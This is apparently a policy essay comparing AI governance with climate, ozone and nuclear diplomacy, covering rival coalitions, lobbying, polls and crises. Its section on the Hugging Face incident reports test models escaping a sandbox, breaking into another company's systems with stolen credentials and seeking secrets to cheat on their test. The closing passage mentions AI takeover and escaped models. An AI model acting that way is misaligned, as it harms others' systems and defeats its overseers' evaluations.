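The first two rules resemble the equal percentage cuts that India and China rejected in climate talks. The third is closest to the extra time that the ozone treaty gave developing countries. The last would require the United States to give up 80% of its computing power.

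Such allowances are riskier with AI, because extra chips would help China catch up faster if it broke the agreement. A fairer freeze could therefore be harder to enforce, and the United States would have a reason other than greed to reject it.

China is unlikely to accept second place permanently, and its state media saw Amodei's pacing proposal as an attempt at containment. At the launch of China's AI organisation in July 2026, President Xi criticised limits on exports of advanced chips, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. He also warned other countries against "overstretching the national security concept", The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* reports.

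A country may be more willing to accept second place if it is temporary. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smallest share partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. This precedent shows that a country can accept a lower rank for a while if it gets something in return, but also that it may later withdraw. In an AI agreement, China would give up less under a pause with a fixed end date and an easing of trade restrictions than under an open-ended freeze.

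### What could the builders offer everyone else?

Most countries do not build frontier AI and so have nothing to pause. They could still promise not to build it, refuse to host unregulated data centres, or enforce common rules in their markets. In return, they might ask for three kinds of benefit.

*Access* means free or cheap use of advanced models. It costs the provider relatively little and could quickly help a country short of doctors or teachers. António Guterres called in Geneva for guaranteed access for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. But a provider, or its government, can switch the service off.

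*Shared revenue* would give countries money to spend as they choose. Under one proposal, called a windfall clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits reached an enormous size, such as 1% of the world economy. The promise costs companies little while such profits seem unlikely. Rich countries' delay in meeting their pledge of $100 billion a year in climate finance suggests that recipients would want a binding contract.

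*Joint research* would let scientists from many countries work in a shared laboratory, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Members would learn skills that no provider could take back. But a joint laboratory working at the frontier would also teach members how to build the systems the agreement was supposed to restrain.

Poorer countries have less bargaining power over advanced AI than they had over climate or ozone. India could bargain over ozone because its planned production of CFCs threatened to offset other countries' cuts. A country that cannot build a frontier model gives up little by promising not to build one, and if it refuses to promise, it does little harm to the countries that can. Its moral claim may be just as strong, since it bears a risk it did nothing to create, but moral claims alone have brought in little money in climate talks.

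That could change as training methods improve and more countries become able to build dangerous systems. Each new developer increases the risk of a catastrophe, so existing developers would then have a selfish reason to pay newcomers to stay out. Some countries already have leverage, such as the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines, and those with important minerals.

Countries can reduce their dependence by pooling their resources. Chatham House gives the example of Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners.

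### Two rival offers

China and the United States have each begun to build a coalition around AI. In July 2025, the Chinese premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), though the Carnegie Endowment noted that the proposal had few details of how it would work. A year later, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed its founding agreement. They included Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). La Verità reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

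WAICO appeals to countries that the American-led system leaves out because it promises them a share in AI. China plans to provide about 5,000 training places through regional centres, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Members want more than training, and at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

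Some experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about appearances than commitments, and that China had helped other countries more by releasing models they could download. They also said few African countries had joined, although The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the 29 signatories. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* cites a comparison between WAICO and the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China gained influence by building ports, railways and telecommunications abroad.

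The American offer, Pax Silica, covers the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and it had 25 members by the following August, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Members can expect investment and a place in the supply chain in return for helping to keep sensitive technology from rivals. In November, ten of them signed a declaration on protecting that technology and agreed to set up five working groups, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

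The funding so far is modest. Tanner and colleagues describe a plan for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a system to speed shipments through Panama's ports. Several experts in their discussion asked what the initiative could offer without a published plan. Hosting part of the supply chain can also harm local people. The Philippines, which expects to join by the end of 2026, has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial centre, but campaigners say it could displace farming and fishing communities, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

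Kazakhstan belongs to both coalitions, and UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO. Competition between the coalitions may get smaller countries better terms. But a bargain over safety would require making benefits conditional on limits to frontier AI, and neither coalition has done this. Each coalition gives its leader a reason to attract members by offering more technology with fewer conditions.

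### When sharing spreads the danger

A solar panel donated to Kenya can replace a diesel generator, and nobody can convert it into a source of emissions. Each order also helps manufacturers cut costs for later buyers. The recipient owns the panel, so a new government in the donor country cannot switch it off.

With a frontier model, those two qualities conflict. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse and block dangerous requests, but it can also withdraw the service for political reasons. If the recipient has the weights, nobody can take the model away or stop the recipient, or a thief, from removing its safeguards.

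Nuclear history shows that technology shared for peaceful purposes can be used for weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India never joined, but Canada had already supplied it with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules, which made some developing countries feel that the promised access had shrunk.

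Countries can share much of AI's benefit without sharing the models themselves, which are the most dangerous part. A new vaccine or a better flood forecast can help people in countries without access to the model used to produce it. Developers could also give away the weights of older models after testing them, and guarantee access to newer ones through contracts that allow suspension only for stated safety reasons. Chinese companies already share models widely, so better testing of those models would help every country that uses them. An expert quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged such testing.

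Helping other countries with cybersecurity directly benefits the donor. A model that finds flaws in hospital software would be dangerous in the hands of criminals, but its developer can send out fixes without releasing the model. Poorer countries may need money and trained staff to install them. Rich countries would have a selfish reason to help, as they did with smallpox, because an attack that spreads through unpatched computers abroad can reach their own.

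## Public pressure, industry opposition and crises

An agreement that rivals consider fair and can check still needs political support at home. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with a foreign government and then need the approval of legislators and interest groups in their own country. Suppose China would join a pause on AI only if the United States eased its limits on chip exports, but the US Senate would approve a pause only if the limits stayed. A treaty would then be impossible, even if both presidents wanted one.

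The real situation may be close to this. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators take part, so even with the support of all 56 Democrats in the new Senate, it would need 11 Republicans. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and that one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Such a ban would take away something that American diplomats could offer in return for restraint. Putnam noted that limits at home can also help negotiators, who can truthfully say that their legislature will accept nothing less.

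### The campaign against climate science

Fossil fuel companies worked to keep American diplomats from signing limits on emissions. In 1989 oil, coal, car and other companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding targets and told the public that the science was unsettled. In 1995 the coalition's own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". They also rejected the main arguments of climate sceptics, but the coalition left that passage out of the version it distributed. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan to recruit scientists who would stress uncertainty to journalists. The group would consider the plan a success when average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science.

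These documents show what the companies intended, but not how much they achieved. Senators also opposed the Kyoto Protocol because it set no limits for China and India, and those from coal states would have worried about jobs even without a campaign. But the companies only had to give 34 senators a reason to wait in order to block ratification, which they could do without convincing most Americans that warming was a myth.

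No comparable campaign by AI companies has come to light, and several of their leaders say publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. A more common argument against limits is that China would go ahead anyway. Senators disagreed about this at a hearing on 30 September 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, suggests that the argument may be convenient for American companies that would rather avoid strict rules. Climate campaigners once gave up on China too, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. This is weak evidence that China would accept limits on AI, because it could make money from solar panels but would have to give something up to slow AI.

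### How investment makes restraint more expensive

The more an industry has built, the harder it is to change, an effect economists call *lock-in*. Suppose a new coal plant can produce electricity for $60 per megawatt-hour, half for building the plant and half for running it, while a new clean plant costs $70. The coal plant emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so before it is built, a carbon price just above $10 a tonne makes the clean plant cheaper. Once the coal plant is built, the money spent building it can't be recovered. Replacing it means spending $70 to save the $30 running cost, so the carbon price has to exceed $40. The plant also has workers, lenders and a town that depends on its taxes by then, all with a reason to oppose the carbon price.

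AI companies are spending on a scale that could have the same effect. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a Chatham House paper, cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. By comparison, the European Union set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act. Share prices also give many people outside these companies a stake in the industry's growth. An opinion article in Common Dreams attributes President Trump's opposition to a slowdown partly to his belief that AI has kept the stock market high.

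Lock-in may still be weaker for AI than for coal. AI chips go out of date within several years, whereas a coal plant can run for forty. A data centre could also keep serving existing models during a pause on more powerful ones, so a pause would mainly threaten the growth that investors have paid for. Losing that growth could still bankrupt a company that had borrowed against it. A finished data centre also employs few people, so it has fewer local defenders than a coal mine. Opposition to data centres grew throughout the 2026 election campaign, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

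### Lobbying and election money

Oil and gas companies spent about $175 million on federal lobbying in 2009, when Congress was considering a national cap on emissions. The House narrowly passed the bill, but the Senate never voted on it. AI developers spend much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each spent a record amount on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A watchdog group put their combined spending at $7.5 million, though the companies' filings add up to $5.8 million. Neither total includes Google, Microsoft or Meta, which also lobby.

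The totals do not show what the companies wanted. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that companies lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). But the filings also cover export controls and safety oversight, on which some companies want stricter rules.

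In the November 2026 elections, AI money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Donors to Leading the Future, a network that favours light regulation, include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, which favours stricter oversight, has received half its money from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The next table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

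| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are not comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Spending did not guarantee either network the result it wanted. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost even though more of this money supported him than opposed him. Leading the Future then spent over $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state her party usually wins.

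Oil companies also disagreed about climate policy, and BP and Shell left the Global Climate Coalition in the late 1990s. But the oil industry never spent anything like this much to support strict rules.

### Executives who ask for rules

David Sacks sees the AI executives' September 2026 call for slower development as an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves, often by keeping competitors out. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that he had accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, after the company supported California's AI transparency law. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he said Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and wanted antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel. He also said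 METR, which might evaluate their rivals, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

Sacks has a point about some proposals. A licence that takes a team of lawyers to obtain would burden a start-up far more than Anthropic, and companies that agree to slow down together could also agree to keep prices high. Other proposals would do little to protect the leading companies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered the 2025 accusation by pointing out that simple rules can exempt start-ups based on their size. The waiting period that Amodei proposes between models would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up.

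A selfish motive would not make a rule bad, as DuPont's support for limits on CFCs suggests. Chesterman observes that technology companies tend to accept regulation in theory but oppose each specific proposal, so their support for particular bills is a better guide to their sincerity. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support California's law publicly before it passed. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. At the time, its president was funding a network that wants those rules to be light.

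### What persuades voters

*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a campaigner, argues that climate advocates spent years on the wrong message. They improved their graphs, repeated that 97% of scientists agreed, and assumed that people who understood the facts would put pressure on governments. They also relied heavily on fear, which often produced denial and helplessness. Arguments about daily life, such as how many school days a child lost to a hot summer, worked better. The campaigner thinks AI safety advocates are repeating the mistake by talking about bioweapons and coups, and recalls that the loudest applause at the UN's Geneva dialogue was for a call to action about AI's effects on children.

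As evidence, the essay cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of Americans worried about job loss and 27% about rogue AI, the lowest figure for any harm. Anthropic (2026) confirms the first number, but the text of its announcement does not give the 27% for rogue AI. That figure still seems correct, because a caption to one of Anthropic's charts in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* also gives it and puts rogue AI last.

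The survey had nearly 52,000 respondents, but it counted people who were only "somewhat worried" as worried. It took place in November and December 2025, and opinion may have changed since. In September 2026, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten respondents thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The questions in these polls differed from Anthropic's, so the results cannot be used to measure how far opinion moved.

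None of them tested which arguments change people's minds, either. The best counterexample to the essay is the warning of human extinction that the researcher Jacob Coxon published on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. It appealed only to fear and, according to Common Dreams, had 153 million views in 36 hours. Frightening messages can evidently win attention, but the campaigner's complaint was about what happens afterwards.

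Policies that address everyday concerns are also less likely to reduce catastrophic risk from AI than they were to limit climate change. Closing a coal plant to give children cleaner air also cuts carbon dioxide, so voters can support it for either reason. But a law that protects children from chatbots or retrains office workers does nothing to stop a model from escaping human control. Advocates who want to use popular worries to reduce catastrophic risk need policies that address both. Legal liability might be one, since 47% of Anthropic's respondents put it among their top three choices, more than chose any other action.

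Public opinion also leaves politicians a good deal of freedom. CBS found that Americans want to slow AI down, but that most also want the United States to develop it faster than China, so a president can claim popular support for either course.

### Does major change need a crisis?

Chesterman argues that crises led to the main institutions of world order. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima. Wilkinson and colleagues also think that fast progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a disaster makes the harm from inaction too great to accept. Their examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks, and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity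 agencies.

Climate disasters have a much poorer record of prompting action. The campaigner lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the Pakistani floods of 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026, none of which seems likely to produce change in proportion to the problem. A disaster is also not always necessary. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol when most of the skin cancers it would prevent were still decades away, and they had agreed on a framework treaty two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. The discovery was a shock, but it was a measurement rather than a catastrophe. Chesterman accepts Montreal as a case of swift action.

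Part of the difference is how easily people can connect a disaster to a cause and a remedy. After Chernobyl, everyone knew which reactor had failed, and within five months governments had agreed on treaties requiring them to report nuclear accidents and help one another, though not to build safer reactors. After a flood, no one can trace it to a particular company's emissions, and cutting emissions will not prevent next year's flood. An AI accident might be more like Chernobyl if investigators can tell whose model caused it.

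Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis alone is not enough. In their cases, the response depended on whether people saw the event as a shared crisis, someone's authority to act was accepted, channels for cooperation already existed, and the main players' incentives were aligned. They want governments to draft treaties and agree on red lines now, because the political opportunity after a disaster is short. The philosopher Roman Krznaric, whom the climate campaigner cites, says a popular movement is also needed. Climate advocates had disasters and ideas for decades before they had a large popular movement.

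### The Hugging Face incident

AI had a small crisis of its own in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models in a supposedly isolated environment, with some safeguards reduced. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. They were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

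Within two days of the disclosure, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. On 23 July two other members, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent evaluation of the most advanced models and reporting of serious incidents. This second bill is so detailed that work on it probably began before the disclosure, so the incident may have drawn attention to the bill without prompting it.

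Pressure increased in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and three state lawmakers asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on pacing. Three senators, two of them Republicans, began work on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. But the senators' main motive was Coxon's resignation, according to people involved, cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. At the end of the month, six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord, and an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in.

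None of these bills had become law by the start of December. House leaders had sent members home to campaign, and Congress has often let technology bills die. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but little followed, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face*.

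People also drew different lessons from the incident. The state lawmakers called it a warning shot, while some commentators played it down because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI, which is almost the opposite of restricting it. By the standards of Wilkinson and colleagues, the incident lacked both an agreed interpretation and an authority with clear power to respond.

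The campaigner expected attention to fade, as it does after floods, but so far it has not. In an exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters in November said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety. Jobs, electricity and later cyberattacks probably contributed as much to this attention as Hugging Face did. The new Congress will be a better test of whether it produces laws.

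### Adaptation as surrender

For years many climate advocates avoided talking about adaptation to warming because they feared governments would treat it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", but by 2008 he had changed his mind.

The campaigner now regards this attitude as a mistake. Help with adaptation arrived late in many of the places that needed it most and is still underfunded. The taboo was probably not the only reason. Rich countries also had a selfish reason to pay for emissions cuts first, because a cut in Bangladesh's emissions benefits them too, while a sea wall there protects Bangladeshis.

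Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whom the campaigner quotes, want AI policy to avoid the same neglect. They argue that controlling which systems companies build and who can use them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They therefore recommend that societies also reduce the harm a capability would do once it has spread. For example, if criminals imitate customers' voices, a bank could stop accepting voices as proof of identity, train staff to spot fakes, and refund victims.

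Prevention can provide time for this work. If a developer keeps control of the first model able to find flaws in hospital software, and a downloadable equivalent appears six months later, hospitals have six months to use the first model to find and repair the flaws. Without those repairs, the delay only postpones the attacks. But the developer may have little incentive to help, because the hospitals pay for the repairs. The liability rule Hawley favours, which he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it", would shift some of that cost to the developer.

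The strongest objection to relying on adaptation is that some harms would leave nobody able to adapt. People usually survive floods and learn from them where to build a sea wall. If an engineered pandemic killed most of humanity, or an AI system took permanent control, people would have no second chance, and refunds and reconstruction would be useless.

But adapting in advance can still make such a disaster less likely. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, which makes it harder for anyone, human or AI, to build a pathogen. Better-defended computer networks would leave fewer places where an escaped model could run undetected. These measures could fail against a system much more capable than their designers, which is a reason to invest in them alongside limits on AI development rather than as a substitute.
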